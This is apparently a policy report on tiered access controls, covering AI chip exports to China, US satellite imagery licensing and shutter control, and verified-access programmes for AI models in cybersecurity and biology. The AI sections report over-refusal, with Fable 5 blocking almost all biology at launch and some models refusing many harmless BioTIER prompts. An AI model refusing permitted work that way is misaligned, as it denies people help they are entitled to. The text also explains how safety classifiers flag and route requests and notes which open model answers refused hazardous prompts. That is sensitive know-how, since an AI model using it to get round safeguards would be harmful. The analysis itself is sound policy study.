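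The threshold for rented chips is equal to about 760 H200s. Morrison Foerster explains that it counts all the chips serving Chinese-owned customers in one data centre or in several linked ones, so an operator cannot avoid it by splitting the work among linked sites. Customers might still rent smaller amounts from data centres that are not linked, though training a large model that way would be awkward. Data centres that already exceed the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) notes that the rule also requires licences for chips going to the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for certain preapproved companies.

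Very few chips may be shipping under these terms. The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License Information for China* (2026) disclosed that companies had asked to sell China 3.4 million chips and that the US government had approved more than 879,000. Outlook India's *US Approved 879,000 AI Chips To China* reports that the approvals ran from December 2025 to May 2026 and included 150,000 chips for Tencent and 75,000 for Alibaba. Both companies are on the Pentagon's list of alleged Chinese military companies.

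Deliveries lagged far behind approvals. In July, a Commerce Department official told Congress that very few H200s had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia's H200 exports to China remain 'trivial' despite approvals*). Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion worth of licensed chips to China in the quarter to 25 October, but in November it said it had stopped shipping them and had no current plans to resume.

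Part of the reason is that the Chinese government has restricted imports of the H200 to reduce dependence on American technology. AsiaOne reports that about 600,000 of the chips were waiting in Hong Kong. This number is hard to reconcile with Nvidia's sales, because $2.4 billion would buy fewer than 100,000 chips at $25,000 each, the price that Burga's figures imply for an H100.

The conditions may be weaker than they look. According to a congressional summary cited in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback on planned chip sale guardrails*, Nvidia passed the draft conditions to Alibaba and ByteDance and relayed their suggested changes to US agencies. It is unclear whether the Commerce Department adopted any. The newspaper also cites a Reuters report that a blacklisted Chinese university with close military ties bought H200s in October.

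### Have the chip limits slowed Chinese AI?

The best evidence that the limits matter is the effort and money Chinese companies have spent getting around them. Miller, in *Jensen Huang or no Jensen Huang, China has an AI problem*, cites estimates that Chinese technology companies rent a fifth of their AI computing power abroad, and that the share could have reached a third in 2027. Tencent reportedly signed a $1.2 billion contract with a data centre in Japan. A White House official said that Moonshot, a leading Chinese developer, had most likely trained part of its K3 model on Nvidia chips in Thailand. Companies would hardly do this if they could buy enough good chips at home. The applications for 3.4 million chips also suggest a shortage, although buyers who expect rationing tend to ask for more than they need.

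The same facts also suggest that the limits are not an effective barrier. If Moonshot did train K3 in Thailand, the controls made training more expensive and less convenient but did not keep the company from the chips. Using the chips there was legal until November 2026, so the effect of closing that route will appear only in models from 2027 onward.

Smuggling weakens the limits further, but nobody knows by how much. In a 2025 paper from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. Their middle estimate, 140,000, is about a sixth of the number that the United States later approved for legal sale in six months. Since 2024, US authorities have been investigating Megaspeed, a Singaporean company that bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips.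 Megaspeed denies wrongdoing.

James Lewis, a fellow at the think tank CEPA, argues that the controls do lasting harm to the country that imposes them by building up its competitors. He says that after the United States blocked exports of satellite parts, European suppliers replaced American ones and advertised their products as free of US controls. After it refused to sell drones to Turkey, Turkey developed its own and became a major exporter. Lewis thinks the computer controls of the 1990s encouraged China to invest in chips, and he expects the current ones to leave China with a stronger AI industry.

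The precedents show that a refused customer will often look for another supplier, but China might have done so even without the restrictions. Its government is now turning away chips that Washington has approved, which suggests that it wants a domestic industry whatever the United States allows. That industry has not caught up. Miller expects Huawei, the leading Chinese maker, to produce only 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2027.

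He attributes this mainly to separate controls on chip-making machines, especially the lithography systems of the Dutch company ASML, which print the circuits. A limit on chips alone would give Huawei a protected market, and its output would presumably grow to fill it. The limit on machines prevents this for now. The computer controls of the 1990s failed partly because anyone could build a powerful cluster from parts on open sale. By contrast, few companies can make an advanced AI chip, and only one makes the most advanced lithography machines. The chip limits are therefore likely to last only as long as China cannot build or buy such machines.

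## Licensing the suppliers: commercial satellite imagery

The United States government runs the GPS satellites itself, but private companies own most of the American satellites whose images are for sale, so the government tiers access to those images by licensing the companies. Unlike an export licence, an operating licence covers a satellite system for its whole life, so the government can attach continuing duties to it, including a duty to obey future orders.

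NOAA's *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2019) sets out the legal basis for licensing. The Outer Space Treaty requires states to authorise and supervise what their private companies do in space. The Land Remote Sensing Policy Act of 1992 gave this job to the US Secretary of Commerce, who acts through the National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA). The licensing rule covers American companies wherever they operate and foreign companies that operate from the United States, but not, for example, a Chinese company operating from China.

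### What each resolution shows

The usual measure of an image's sharpness is ground sample distance, the distance on the ground between the centres of neighbouring pixels. A smaller distance means a sharper image. Halving it puts four times as many pixels on the same object, so going from 2 metres to 25 centimetres puts 64 times as many.

The table is based on a car 4.5 metres long and 1.8 metres wide. The last column gives examples from the National Imagery Interpretability Rating Scale, which US analysts use to grade images. Grades correspond only roughly to resolution, because haze, shadow and contrast also affect them.

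| Ground sample distance | Pixels on the car | What a trained analyst can typically identify |
|---|---|---|
| 2 m | 2 | The type of a large fighter aircraft; separate railway tracks |
| 1 m | 8 | The type of a railway wagon; whether a radar is on a vehicle or a trailer |
| 50 cm | 32 | Whether a car is a sedan or a station wagon |
| 25 cm | 130 | Individual railway sleepers; ladders and vents on an electronics van |

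A government might want to limit how recent satellite images are as well as how sharp they are, because a slightly blurred image from this morning may be more useful to an attacker than a perfect one from last month.

### The 1994 directive

Before 1994 the US government discouraged private companies from selling high-quality satellite images. Foreign competition had made this policy hard to defend, according to a memo to President Clinton declassified with the White House's *US Policy on Foreign Access to Remote Sensing Space Capabilities* (1994). Russia, France, China, Japan and the European Space Agency already had space industries, Israel and India were among those building them, and the memo said "the US lead is eroding". The Commerce Department expected a market worth $5 billion to $15 billion a year by the turn of the century.

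The directive told officials to look favourably on any system whose capabilities were already on the world market or planned for it. In return, licensed companies accepted several conditions:

- They had to keep a year's record of what their satellites had photographed on request, and let the government see it.
- They could not change how a satellite operated without approval.
- They needed government approval for their encryption devices, and had to transmit data in a format that the government could use in a crisis.
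- They had to stop collecting or distributing pictures, to the extent necessary, when the Secretary of Commerce required it for national security or foreign policy.

The last of these is called shutter control. The Secretary had to consult the Secretary of Defense or State before using it, and any of them could appeal to the President. A new policy replaced the directive in April 2003 but kept this power.

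Shutter control suits a technology that is harmless most of the time. The government can allow imagery sales in peacetime and suspend sales of images of one area during a war, whereas Selective Availability degraded the civilian GPS signal worldwide.

### Sharper pictures for the government

For years, licences also limited the resolution of images that companies could sell to the public. GeoEye-1, an American satellite launched in 2008, took images at a resolution of 41 centimetres. The US government received them at that resolution, but the licence required the company to degrade them for everyone else by resampling them to 50 centimetres, which removed about a third of the pixels.

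The government relaxed its resolution limit as satellites improved. In late 2000 it licensed American systems with a resolution of 50 centimetres, when Israel's first commercial imaging satellite, EROS A, offered 1.8 metres. In June 2014 it allowed the company DigitalGlobe to sell pictures at 40 centimetres immediately and at 25 centimetres from six months after its next satellite, WorldView-3, began operating. By then the French Pléiades satellites were selling pictures at 50 centimetres. WorldView-3's best resolution was 31 centimetres, so the 25-centimetre limit did not restrict any satellite in orbit.

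When the government set these limits, they therefore allowed American companies to sell better imagery than their foreign competitors did. They were more generous than the computer limits of the 1990s, which made sense because the government was a large customer of the imagery industry and wanted American suppliers to lead.

### The limit on pictures of Israel

Congress set a special rule for Israel in 1996. Under the Kyl-Bingaman Amendment, American companies may sell satellite images of Israel only if the images are no more detailed than those available from other commercial sources. In principle, the permitted level of detail rises as foreign companies sell more detailed images.

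In practice, the Department of Commerce has to study the market and set a resolution limit, which for many years was 2 metres. In October 2018 the department reviewed foreign sources and kept that limit (Department of Commerce, 2018). In July 2020, its *Notice of Findings Regarding Commercial Availability of Non-U.S. Satellite Imagery* (2020) changed the limit to 40 centimetres, which allows 25 times as many pixels in an image of the same area.

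The foreign market is unlikely to have improved that much in 21 months. Both reviews tested whether pictures were "readily and consistently available" in sufficient quantities from non-US sources. For the 2020 finding, officials analysed samples and found that buyers could get pictures sharper than 2 metres from foreign operators, foreign resellers and even resellers in the United States.

The change followed a campaign by two archaeological researchers, as one of them recounts in *EAMENA leads reform on satellite imagery restrictions in the Levant* (Fradley, 2020). Their project monitors endangered sites in the region, and the 2-metre limit had affected its work. The old limit might have lasted longer if nobody had had a reason to complain and the patience to collect evidence. The department now invites the public to send evidence that foreign companies sell sharper images. The limit was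 still 40 centimetres in October 2023, according to Payload's *Limits on Collecting Satellite Imagery Over Israel Continue*.

### The three tiers of 2020

In 2020 NOAA rebuilt the whole licensing system around the question that Congress had asked about Israel. An earlier draft would have divided satellites into "low risk" and "high risk". The Space Review describes the final version, which came out in May, as a surprising turn in the industry's favour. It sorts satellites by what else is on the market:

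| Tier | Who else sells substantially the same data | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Someone outside US licensing, such as a foreign company | Basic duties and the limit on Israel |
| 2 | Only other US licensees | The same, plus shutter control and limits on photographing other satellites |
| 3 | Nobody | The same as Tier 2, plus temporary conditions written for that system |

The scheme assigns tiers to suppliers, and a supplier's tier determines how much the government may later withhold from its customers. Tier 1 is exempt from shutter control because foreign companies sell the same pictures, so ordering an American company to stop would achieve little. When only American companies sell the pictures, the government can order all of them to stop at once, leaving an adversary with no other source.

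How well this works depends on the definitions. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing of Private Remote Sensing Space Systems* (2020) counts data as available if someone other than a government can obtain it readily and consistently. Two kinds of data are "substantially the same" if one is a market substitute for the other. Officials must compare resolution, the parts of the spectrum covered, how often a satellite returns to the same place, the local time of its pictures, and any restrictions that foreign governments impose. A satellite with ordinary resolution can therefore be in Tier 3 if it returns unusually often.

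NOAA assigns the tier within seven days of accepting an application as complete, and has 60 days in all to grant or refuse the licence. It must presume that the applicant will obey the rules unless it has specific, credible evidence otherwise. To help assign tiers, it publishes benchmarks of what foreign systems can do, such as *Remote Sensing License Tiering* (2023), which covers the second quarter of that year.

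A system can move to a less restrictive tier when foreign competitors catch up, but it can move to a more restrictive one only if the company asks for a change to its licence. After issuing a licence, the government can add conditions only at the company's request or as a penalty for breaking the rules. This lets companies plan around their licence, which matters to investors who pay for a satellite years before it earns anything. However, it also prevents the government from adding conditions in response to a new danger.

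### How the temporary conditions expire

The temporary conditions on Tier 3 systems are the most original part of the rule. The Secretary of Defense or State has 21 days to propose them. NOAA then considers six points:

- whether the risk is specific and compelling;
- whether the condition would be effective against it;
- whether the condition covers only data that nobody else sells;
- whether the government is unable to deal with the risk in some other way at present;
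- whether any less restrictive measure would do;
- whether the company could reduce the risk by some alternative action.

This is close to the four-part test set out earlier for a lower tier, but it has a serious weakness. NOAA must accept the Defense or State Department's judgement on all six points as final, so the department that wants the condition also judges its own case for it.

The time limit is a stronger check. A condition can last one year, and NOAA can extend it twice, for up to a year each time. Any further extension requires a request from the Secretary of Defense or State, who cannot delegate the decision. The first year starts only when the company delivers data good enough to show what its system can do, or when the Defense or State Department gets such data elsewhere. If a company gets its licence two years before its first useful pictures, the conditions could last until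 five years after the licence, or three years into the satellite's working life, without a further extension.

The first conditions expired on 19 July 2023, three years after the rule took effect. According to the Office of Space Commerce's *NOAA Eliminates Restrictive Operating Conditions From Commercial Remote Sensing Satellite Licenses*, NOAA removed 39 of them. The office described the three years as time for the government to find its own ways of reducing the risk, a task previously left to the companies. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that the Defense Department had not made a compelling case for keeping the conditions. Officials did not publish a list of the removed conditions because each set belonged to an individual company's licence.

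According to ExecutiveGov, the main changes gave companies more freedom to revisit the same place quickly and to photograph objects other than the Earth, and removed NOAA's temporary conditions on one type of radar satellite. Companies could also photograph more than 99% of the Earth's surface and sell the pictures. The remaining area could still be large, since 1% of the surface is about 5 million square kilometres, which is bigger than India. Israel covers only about 22,000 square kilometres.

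When their conditions ended, unique systems stayed in Tier 3 and remained subject to shutter control, so in effect they had the same obligations as Tier 2 systems.

### Withholding pictures without giving an order

The US government has never formally used shutter control, according to *Blind Spots* (Columbia Journalism Review, 2026), but it has found other ways to restrict access to satellite images.

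In October 2001, at the start of the war in Afghanistan, only one commercial satellite could photograph the country at high resolution. The Pentagon bought all the satellite's available time there, an approach that worked because there was only one seller. The government did not have to make a national security finding, and the company had little reason to object because it was being paid.

In March 2025 the US government used its position as a buyer of commercial imagery, rather than any licence condition, against an ally. It had been sharing the images with Ukraine through its own platform, and it temporarily suspended Ukraine's access when President Trump paused intelligence and aid. CJR reports that companies such as Vantor, formerly Maxar, then saw more interest from governments that wanted their own imaging systems. If a government rewards allies with a higher tier of access and then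 withdraws it to put pressure on them, other allies have a reason to find a substitute.

The largest case began after the United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. The California company Planet Labs, whose more than 200 satellites can photograph most of the world's land every day, restricted its pictures in stages:

| Date | Restriction |
|---|---|
| 6 March | Four-day hold on new pictures of the Gulf states, Iraq and nearby conflict zones |
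| 11 March | Delay extended to 14 days and to all of Iran |
| 4 April | Indefinite hold, covering pictures back to 9 March, with case-by-case exceptions |
| July | Pictures of Iran released |
| November | Access to the wider region partly restored |

Planet told customers in April that the government had asked all providers to voluntarily withhold pictures of the area (Shakil, 2026, *Satellite firm Planet Labs to indefinitely withhold Iran war images*, Reuters). Vantor said nobody had contacted it, though it was restricting pictures of parts of the Middle East under its own policy. The Pentagon would not comment, so it is unclear how many companies received the request.

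The restrictions spread well beyond Iran and American bases. The Ukrainian outlet LB.ua (2026), citing the BBC, reported that limits on Israel, Lebanon, Iraq and Gaza stayed in place when Planet released the Iranian pictures in July. Militarnyi's *U.S. Pressures Satellite Companies to Restrict Access to Middle East Imagery* (2026) describes a *New York Times* article in which the analyst Ollie Ballinger and the journalist Zach Toombs give a plausible reason why companies complied: the US government is their largest customer.

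By requesting a hold instead of ordering one, the government also avoids several conditions, and a company that has agreed to the request has nothing to appeal. An order under the 2020 rule requires a decision by the Secretary of Defense or State, has to be temporary, and cannot bind a Tier 1 company. According to CJR, the government also gave assurances in 2020 that restrictions would cover the smallest area for the shortest time necessary.

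### What the blackout denied Iran

Officials and members of Congress suspected that Iran was using commercial pictures to choose targets. CJR found no evidence that Iranian forces had used pictures from any American company, and Iran had other sources. Business Today's *From Silicon Valley to orbit* reports that Iran's Revolutionary Guards bought a Chinese imaging satellite in September 2024 and used it to watch American bases, including Prince Sultan Air Base in Saudi Arabia. The satellite had belonged to a constellation operated by the Chinese company Chang Guang. In May 2026 the United States sanctioned Chang Guang and others accused of supplying pictures that enabled Iranian strikes. China denied the reports.

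Kevin O'Connell, a former director of the Office of Space Commerce, said that Chinese and other competitors quickly offered images of the places that American companies had stopped showing, according to Militarnyi. These substitutes were probably good enough for fixed targets such as hangars or radar sites. Planet's advantage was daily coverage, which no other commercial company matched, and that would matter most against moving targets.

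A short delay removes most of this advantage. A two-week-old picture of a ship or a mobile launcher is little help in aiming at it. Sam Lair, a researcher at the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, told CJR that a two-week delay "solves the targeting problem" and doubted that an indefinite hold added anything. Older pictures could still help an enemy see which buildings had survived or been repaired, so an indefinite hold gave some extra protection, but it was small compared with what other users lost.

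Journalists had used Planet's pictures to investigate a strike that killed about 175 people at a girls' school in Minab, Iran, and to conclude that an American missile was probably responsible. GIJN's *Satellite Companies Restrict Journalists' Access to Images from the Iran War* (2026) quotes Carlos Gonzalez of the investigative group Bellingcat as saying that even a two-week delay made it harder to establish facts as events developed. In *'It probably will start a precedent'*, Victoria Samson of the Secure World Foundation suggested that the hold affected the American public's understanding more than the battlefield.

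*The Washington Post* had to rely on recent pictures of the damage that Iran had released. It checked these against older Planet images and lower-resolution European ones, and counted 217 damaged or destroyed structures at 15 American military sites, far more than officials had acknowledged.

The request may still have been useful, since officials may have had classified evidence to support it. But on the public evidence, the blackout failed the test of scarce substitutes for fixed sites, because substitutes were available, and it withheld images of moving targets for much longer than any one image would have stayed dangerous.

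### Whether foreign availability kept the limits current

Tying tiers to the foreign market helped with a problem seen in the computer controls, where a limit could stay unchanged for years while products overtook it. Under the 2020 rule, a system moves down a tier when NOAA finds that foreign competitors have caught up. Conditions on unique systems expire unless officials make a case for keeping them, and in 2023 they did not make one. NOAA, quoted in SpaceWatch.Global (2023), contrasted this with the earlier approach, which tried to control each system's risk "in perpetuity".

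The expiry date probably helped more than the market test. The limit on Israel had a market test from the start, yet it stayed at 2 metres even after foreign pictures had become five times sharper. It had no expiry date, so the government faced no consequence for leaving an out-of-date finding in place. A better version would lapse every two years or so unless officials published a new finding.

A second weakness is that the rule measures availability in peacetime, and foreign suppliers may behave differently in a war. Bellingcat found that pictures of Gaza, Israel and part of the West Bank from the European Union's public Copernicus satellites had been appearing about a day late since March 2026. Libnanews' *Satellite images* (2026) reports that the European Commission confirmed in November that it was restricting some pictures, without naming the places, and that an earlier delay over the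 Gulf of Oman had followed an American request. If allies join in, withholding can work for some satellites that the rule treats as impossible to control. But China has no reason to join, and a single willing seller is enough to make the pictures available.

The 2026 case exposed the larger gap in the 2020 rule, which limits what the government may put in a licence but not what it may buy or ask for as a customer. Informal controls became more attractive as the formal ones became tidier. The House Intelligence Committee has now asked the Pentagon and the Director of National Intelligence for a plan to regulate satellite companies that work with the government, which could bring such requests under written rules or add to the pressure on companies. For the tiers to have much effect in a war, the plan would have to require a stated risk, a defined area and an end date for voluntary holds, as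 the 2020 rule does for Tier 3 conditions.

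## Telling users apart: verified access to AI models for security and biology

Unlike a satellite company, which can withhold pictures of a war zone without knowing who wants them, an AI company often needs to know who sent a request before it can decide whether to answer. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) gives the example of a user asking a model to find vulnerabilities in some code. The user may want to repair the code or to break into a computer that runs it, and the correct answer is the same in both cases.

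Biology has the same difficulty. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) points out that scientists have to grow a pathogen to make a live vaccine against it, and that the blood pressure drug captopril came from work on the toxic parts of snake venom.

In 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic responded with trusted access programmes. The public gets a version of a model that blocks many ambiguous requests, and people who prove who they are and what they do get one that blocks fewer. These programmes sort users mainly by occupation and employer, whereas the US order of June 2026 sorted them by nationality.

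### How developers limit the public model

Developers train a model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as one for help stealing passwords. For ambiguous requests, they add classifiers, smaller AI systems that monitor users' requests and the model's outputs. When a classifier detects a risky request, the provider can block it or pass it to a weaker model. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* describes sending high-risk traffic from GPT-5.3-Codex to the older GPT-5.2, and Anthropic's Fable 5 passes biology requests to Opus 5.

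Passing a request to a weaker model degrades capability only for flagged requests, while Selective Availability degraded every civilian GPS position. A user whose harmless question triggers the classifier usually still gets an answer, but a less expert one.

To build its biology classifier, Anthropic wrote rules separating allowed from restricted content, produced training examples from the rules, and trained the classifier on them. It then tested whether the classifier caught dangerous requests. The company includes a safety margin, so the classifier also blocks some requests that are very likely harmless.

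At launch this margin was so wide that Fable 5 blocked almost all biology. Anthropic reasoned that a narrower classifier would have taken weeks or months longer and delayed the model for everyone else. An update in August 2026 cut biology requests passed to Opus 5 by about 85%, mainly by allowing everyday health and educational questions. Virology, toxicology and molecular design stayed restricted, so professional biologists gained little.

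The limits on security work have also narrowed. According to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, that model interrupts users of the company's coding tool about 60% less often than Fable 5 did at first. The public may now use it to find vulnerabilities, but not to write exploits, which are programs that take advantage of them. Penetration testing, an authorised attempt to break into a system, also goes to the weaker Opus models.

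A developer must also decide whether to tell users about a downgrade. Anthropic at first hid some of Fable 5's other safeguards. In a statement that Willison (2026) reproduced in June, it explained that a visible safeguard has to be robust because attackers can probe it, while a hidden one can be narrower and cause fewer false alarms. The company nevertheless called hiding them the wrong trade-off and made them visible. Hiding a downgrade creates another problem in a tiered system, because legitimate users who don't know about it have no reason to apply for the upper tier.

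Verified users may get the same model with looser classifiers, or a different model. Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards. For verified users, OpenAI has loosened the classifiers on its ordinary models and trained separate versions that refuse less.

### OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber

OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber on 5 February 2026, together with GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it rated "high" for cybersecurity on its own risk scale. Fortune (2026) quoted the company as saying it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could fully automate cyberattacks and was taking precautions. Individuals could verify their identity through an automated check, and a limited set of organisations could get more permissive models by invitation.

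In April, OpenAI's *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) announced that the programme would expand to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams. It also introduced GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version trained to refuse security work less often and to analyse compiled software without its source code. Constellation Research's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.4-Cyber, beefed-up Trusted Access for Cyber program* (2026) notes that the announcement came a week after Anthropic's restricted release of Mythos.

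On 7 May, OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) set out three levels:

| Level | Users | Intended work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | Everyone | General work and programming, with standard safeguards |
| GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access | Verified defenders | Most defensive work, such as analysing malicious software and testing repairs |
| GPT-5.5-Cyber | Selected defenders of critical infrastructure | Authorised penetration testing and simulated attacks |

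OpenAI trained the first GPT-5.5-Cyber, the model for users at the top level of access, mainly to refuse fewer requests. It did not intend the model to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

The company published examples of how the levels differ. In one, a user asks for an exploit for a known flaw in web software to check that a repair works. The public version refuses or offers something safer, such as a tool that detects vulnerable versions of the software. With Trusted Access, the model writes the exploit and instructions.

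The user then wants to run the exploit against a live website. GPT-5.5 with Trusted Access declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber writes a program to do it. The published exchange does not show who owns the website. At this level of access, OpenAI has to rely on its checks on the customer to compensate for what the model cannot verify about the target.

Even for users with Trusted Access, the safeguards still block requests to steal passwords, hide inside a system, deploy malicious software or attack other people's systems.

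From 1 June, individuals using the most permissive models also had to turn on stronger account protection. This requires a physical security key or a passkey (a cryptographic login that replaces the password) and disables account recovery by email or text message. OpenAI warns that its support staff cannot help anyone who loses access. Organisations can instead attest that their own login system resists phishing, the use of fake websites to steal login details.

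### Anthropic's Project Glasswing and Cyber Verification Program

Anthropic started with a much smaller group. In April 2026, it gave early access to Mythos Preview, under the name Project Glasswing, to selected organisations that secure the world's most critical software.

About 50 businesses and organisations took part at first, according to Futurism's *Myth or Mythos*. When Anthropic proposed adding roughly 70 more, White House officials objected on security grounds. One source also mentioned a fear that Mythos would use up computing capacity the government needed.

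In June, Anthropic added about 150 partners in more than 15 countries to its restricted cybersecurity AI program (Yeni Şafak, *Anthropic expands AI security program to shield critical infrastructure*, 2026). By then, existing partners had found more than 10,000 high-severity or critical flaws (Tolomia, *Anthropic is expanding its restricted cybersecurity AI program to roughly 200 partners*, 2026).

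Anthropic also ran a broader programme that gave vetted security professionals access to its less capable Opus and Sonnet models with fewer blocks. On 6 October 2026 it divided this programme into three tiers and added Mythos to all of them. The table is based on Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work allowed | Responding to attacks, analysing malicious software, confirming that vulnerabilities are real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids and interbank transfers |
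| Who can apply | Organisations and individuals | Testing firms and organisations' own attack-testing teams | Organisations authorised to test such systems |
| Maximum users | No default limit | 75 | 25 |
| Security conditions | Multi-factor login | Phishing-resistant login, organisation-controlled devices, background checks | The same, plus single sign-on and malware protection on managed devices |
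| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks, though demand is causing delays | None |

An individual applying for Defense Access needs a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. Red Team Access requires evidence of past work. A testing firm can qualify with a recognised accreditation or recent public credit for finding a vulnerability. A small firm with neither needs a business registration at least a year old, two certified testers and a recent report, contract or client reference. This evidence takes longer to fake than an identity document, but it favours established firms over new ones.

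All three tiers prohibit mass destruction of data, denial-of-service attacks (which overload a system to make it unavailable), physical damage, extortion and election interference. They also prohibit any request with a stated malicious purpose, but this rule does not catch users who leave their malicious purpose unstated. Approved users still find some permitted work blocked by mistake.

Approval initially covers security work on an organisation's own systems. A firm that wants to serve clients needs separate permission, and its clients may receive finished reports but may not prompt the model themselves.

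**Data retention.** Participants normally have to let Anthropic keep their data so that it can look for misuse, which may be visible only across a series of requests. Organisations that already have an exemption for Fable or Mythos can use the programme for internal work without retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system in which customers keep the data in their own cloud storage and, by default, carry out any human review themselves. This would protect confidential work, but it would be a weak safeguard against an organisation whose managers were misusing the model.

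**Login rules.** Until 15 December 2026, Defense Access accepts ordinary multi-factor login and API keys that expire within seven days. After that date, it requires phishing-resistant login and no longer accepts static or long-lived keys. Short-lived keys limit how long a thief can use them, just as expiring GPS keys limited the use of stolen military receivers.

Anthropic and the US government together review every application for Specialized Access in depth. Members of Project Glasswing moved into this tier without needing new approval for current models. The published terms do not specify whether the government can veto an applicant, which makes it hard for a rejected organisation to know whose decision to challenge. OpenAI says it gave GPT-5.4-Cyber to US and UK government institutes to test, which is a different role from helping to choose the model's users.

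Anthropic's reasons for refusing applicants go beyond doubts about identity. An October version of Anthropic's rules for the programme mentions the risk that someone could divert the capability or that a government could compel a company to hand over access. Anthropic is also more cautious about applicants that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, whereas military users were the upper tier for GPS.

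### Verified access for biology

Anthropic verifies users for security and biology separately. Its security programme changes only the cyber safeguards, while its Life Sciences Verification Program gives professionals access to Mythos with looser limits on biological research. Anthropic developed the life sciences program with the US government. By 27 August the first participants had enrolled, according to Anthropic, while other biologists were still limited to Opus models.

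OpenAI has two access routes, both for organisations. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* covers the company's general models. An applicant must show a research purpose that fits its institution's mission and name someone to watch for insider threats. It must also report any suspected misuse or unauthorised access within 24 hours.

The other route leads to GPT-Rosalind, a specialised model for life sciences. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Rosalind for life sciences research* (2026) describes its launch in April for qualified business customers in the United States and its expansion in September to eligible organisations worldwide. These organisations must have a beneficial purpose, proper safety oversight, and secure systems that only approved staff can use. Independent security researchers can join the first level of either company's cyber programme, but OpenAI's biology programmes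 have no equivalent for independent biologists.

These conditions make sense if an organisation can supervise its researchers better than a distant AI company can. They depend on the quality of that supervision, which varies between institutions and is hard for the AI company to observe.

### How much the public tier blocks

SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation, has built a test that measures both ways a public tier can fail, by answering dangerous questions and by refusing harmless ones. *BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) sorts 542 prompts into three risk tiers and recommends who should get answers to each.

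| Risk tier | Prompts | Example of content | Who should get answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | Ways to obtain live dangerous pathogens | Nobody, apart from researchers testing the safeguards |
| Biomedical Dual-Use Research of Concern | 149 | Detailed general methods of virus engineering | Verified scientists with institutional oversight |
| Related Biology | 144 | Harmless biology, including basic questions about risky topics | Everyone |

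Fifteen specialists with doctorates wrote the prompts, and each prompt had to pass three rounds of review. The researchers gave every prompt to each of 52 models ten times. If the provider's system blocked a request, they counted it as a refusal. Otherwise, three smaller AI models voted on whether the answer contained the substance of what the user wanted. The vote did not cover whether the answer was correct, so the test measures how a model is restricted rather than how much it would help an attacker.

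The models refused between 5.6% and 96.4% of the prompts in the two hazardous tiers. Claude Sonnet 4.6, which refused the most, answered only 76.3% of the harmless ones, while most models answered over 98%. Sonnet's mistakes clustered in the ten of 24 harmless themes that are deliberately close to the boundary, so it refused a smaller share of ordinary biology questions.

Even the strictest models shared a gap. One theme in the highest-risk tier accounted for 42% to 45% of the hazardous prompts that the four best-performing models answered. Most of the 52 models answered every prompt on that theme, so a developer that compared its model only with competitors' models would not have noticed the gap.

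Repeat runs showed that a model's restrictions can change within weeks. The table combines the paper's results with later ones from SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026).

| Model | Period in 2026 | Hazardous prompts refused | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | May to July | 45.5% to 73.5% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| GPT-5.5 | May to July | 67.2% to 52.3% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
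| Grok 4.20 | May to July | 80.2% to 68.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | May to July | 94.9% to 95.0% | Changed by about 2 points at most |
| Grok 4.7 | Early October to early November | 88.5% to about 80% | Rose slightly, within 97% to 99% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 29 October to 5 November | Stayed near 99% | 37.3% to 56.7% |

In a single week, Opus 5.5 began answering about 28 more of the 144 harmless prompts, while its refusals of hazardous ones barely changed. SecureBio traced the change to fewer blocks by the provider's system, which suggests that Anthropic had adjusted its classifiers. The earlier setting had therefore withheld many answers for little safety benefit, at least on these prompts. About 62 harmless prompts still went unanswered.

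A regulator who relied on the figures published at a model's launch would have missed all of these changes. Regular tests take less work than the reviews that the computer controls needed, since anyone with access to the prompts can repeat them. But BioTIER tests models as ordinary users find them, so it doesn't measure how well the upper tier works, such as how often a verified virologist is still blocked.

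The results also show that someone whom Claude refuses can easily find another model that will answer. DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model, answered 379 of the 398 hazardous prompts at least some of the time, and adding five more models raised the total only to 388. The answer may not be good enough to use, however, since the permissive models are generally less capable than the strict ones.

### What a screening check can achieve

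Even an accurate check makes many mistakes. Suppose 10,000 people apply for verified access and 20 of them are malicious. The check stops 90% of the malicious applicants and wrongly rejects 5% of the other 9,980.

- Malicious applicants admitted: 20 × 0.10 = 2
- Legitimate applicants turned away: 9,980 × 0.05 = 499

The check has reduced the malicious share of users from 1 in 500 to about 1 in 4,700. But of the 517 people it has rejected, only 18 were malicious, so more than 96% were legitimate. A rejection is therefore poor evidence that someone is dangerous, and it would be unfair to share lists of rejected applicants as if they were lists of dangerous people.

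The balance depends on how strict the check is and whether people can try again. Anthropic lets applicants reapply after seven days. The table assumes that everyone who fails tries once more, and that the two results are independent. Its last row shows a stricter check with no second attempt.

| Check (invented figures) | Attackers admitted | Legitimate users turned away |
|---|---|---|
| Stops 90% of attackers, wrongly rejects 5% of others | 2 | 499 |
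| The same check, with one more attempt | About 4 | About 25 |
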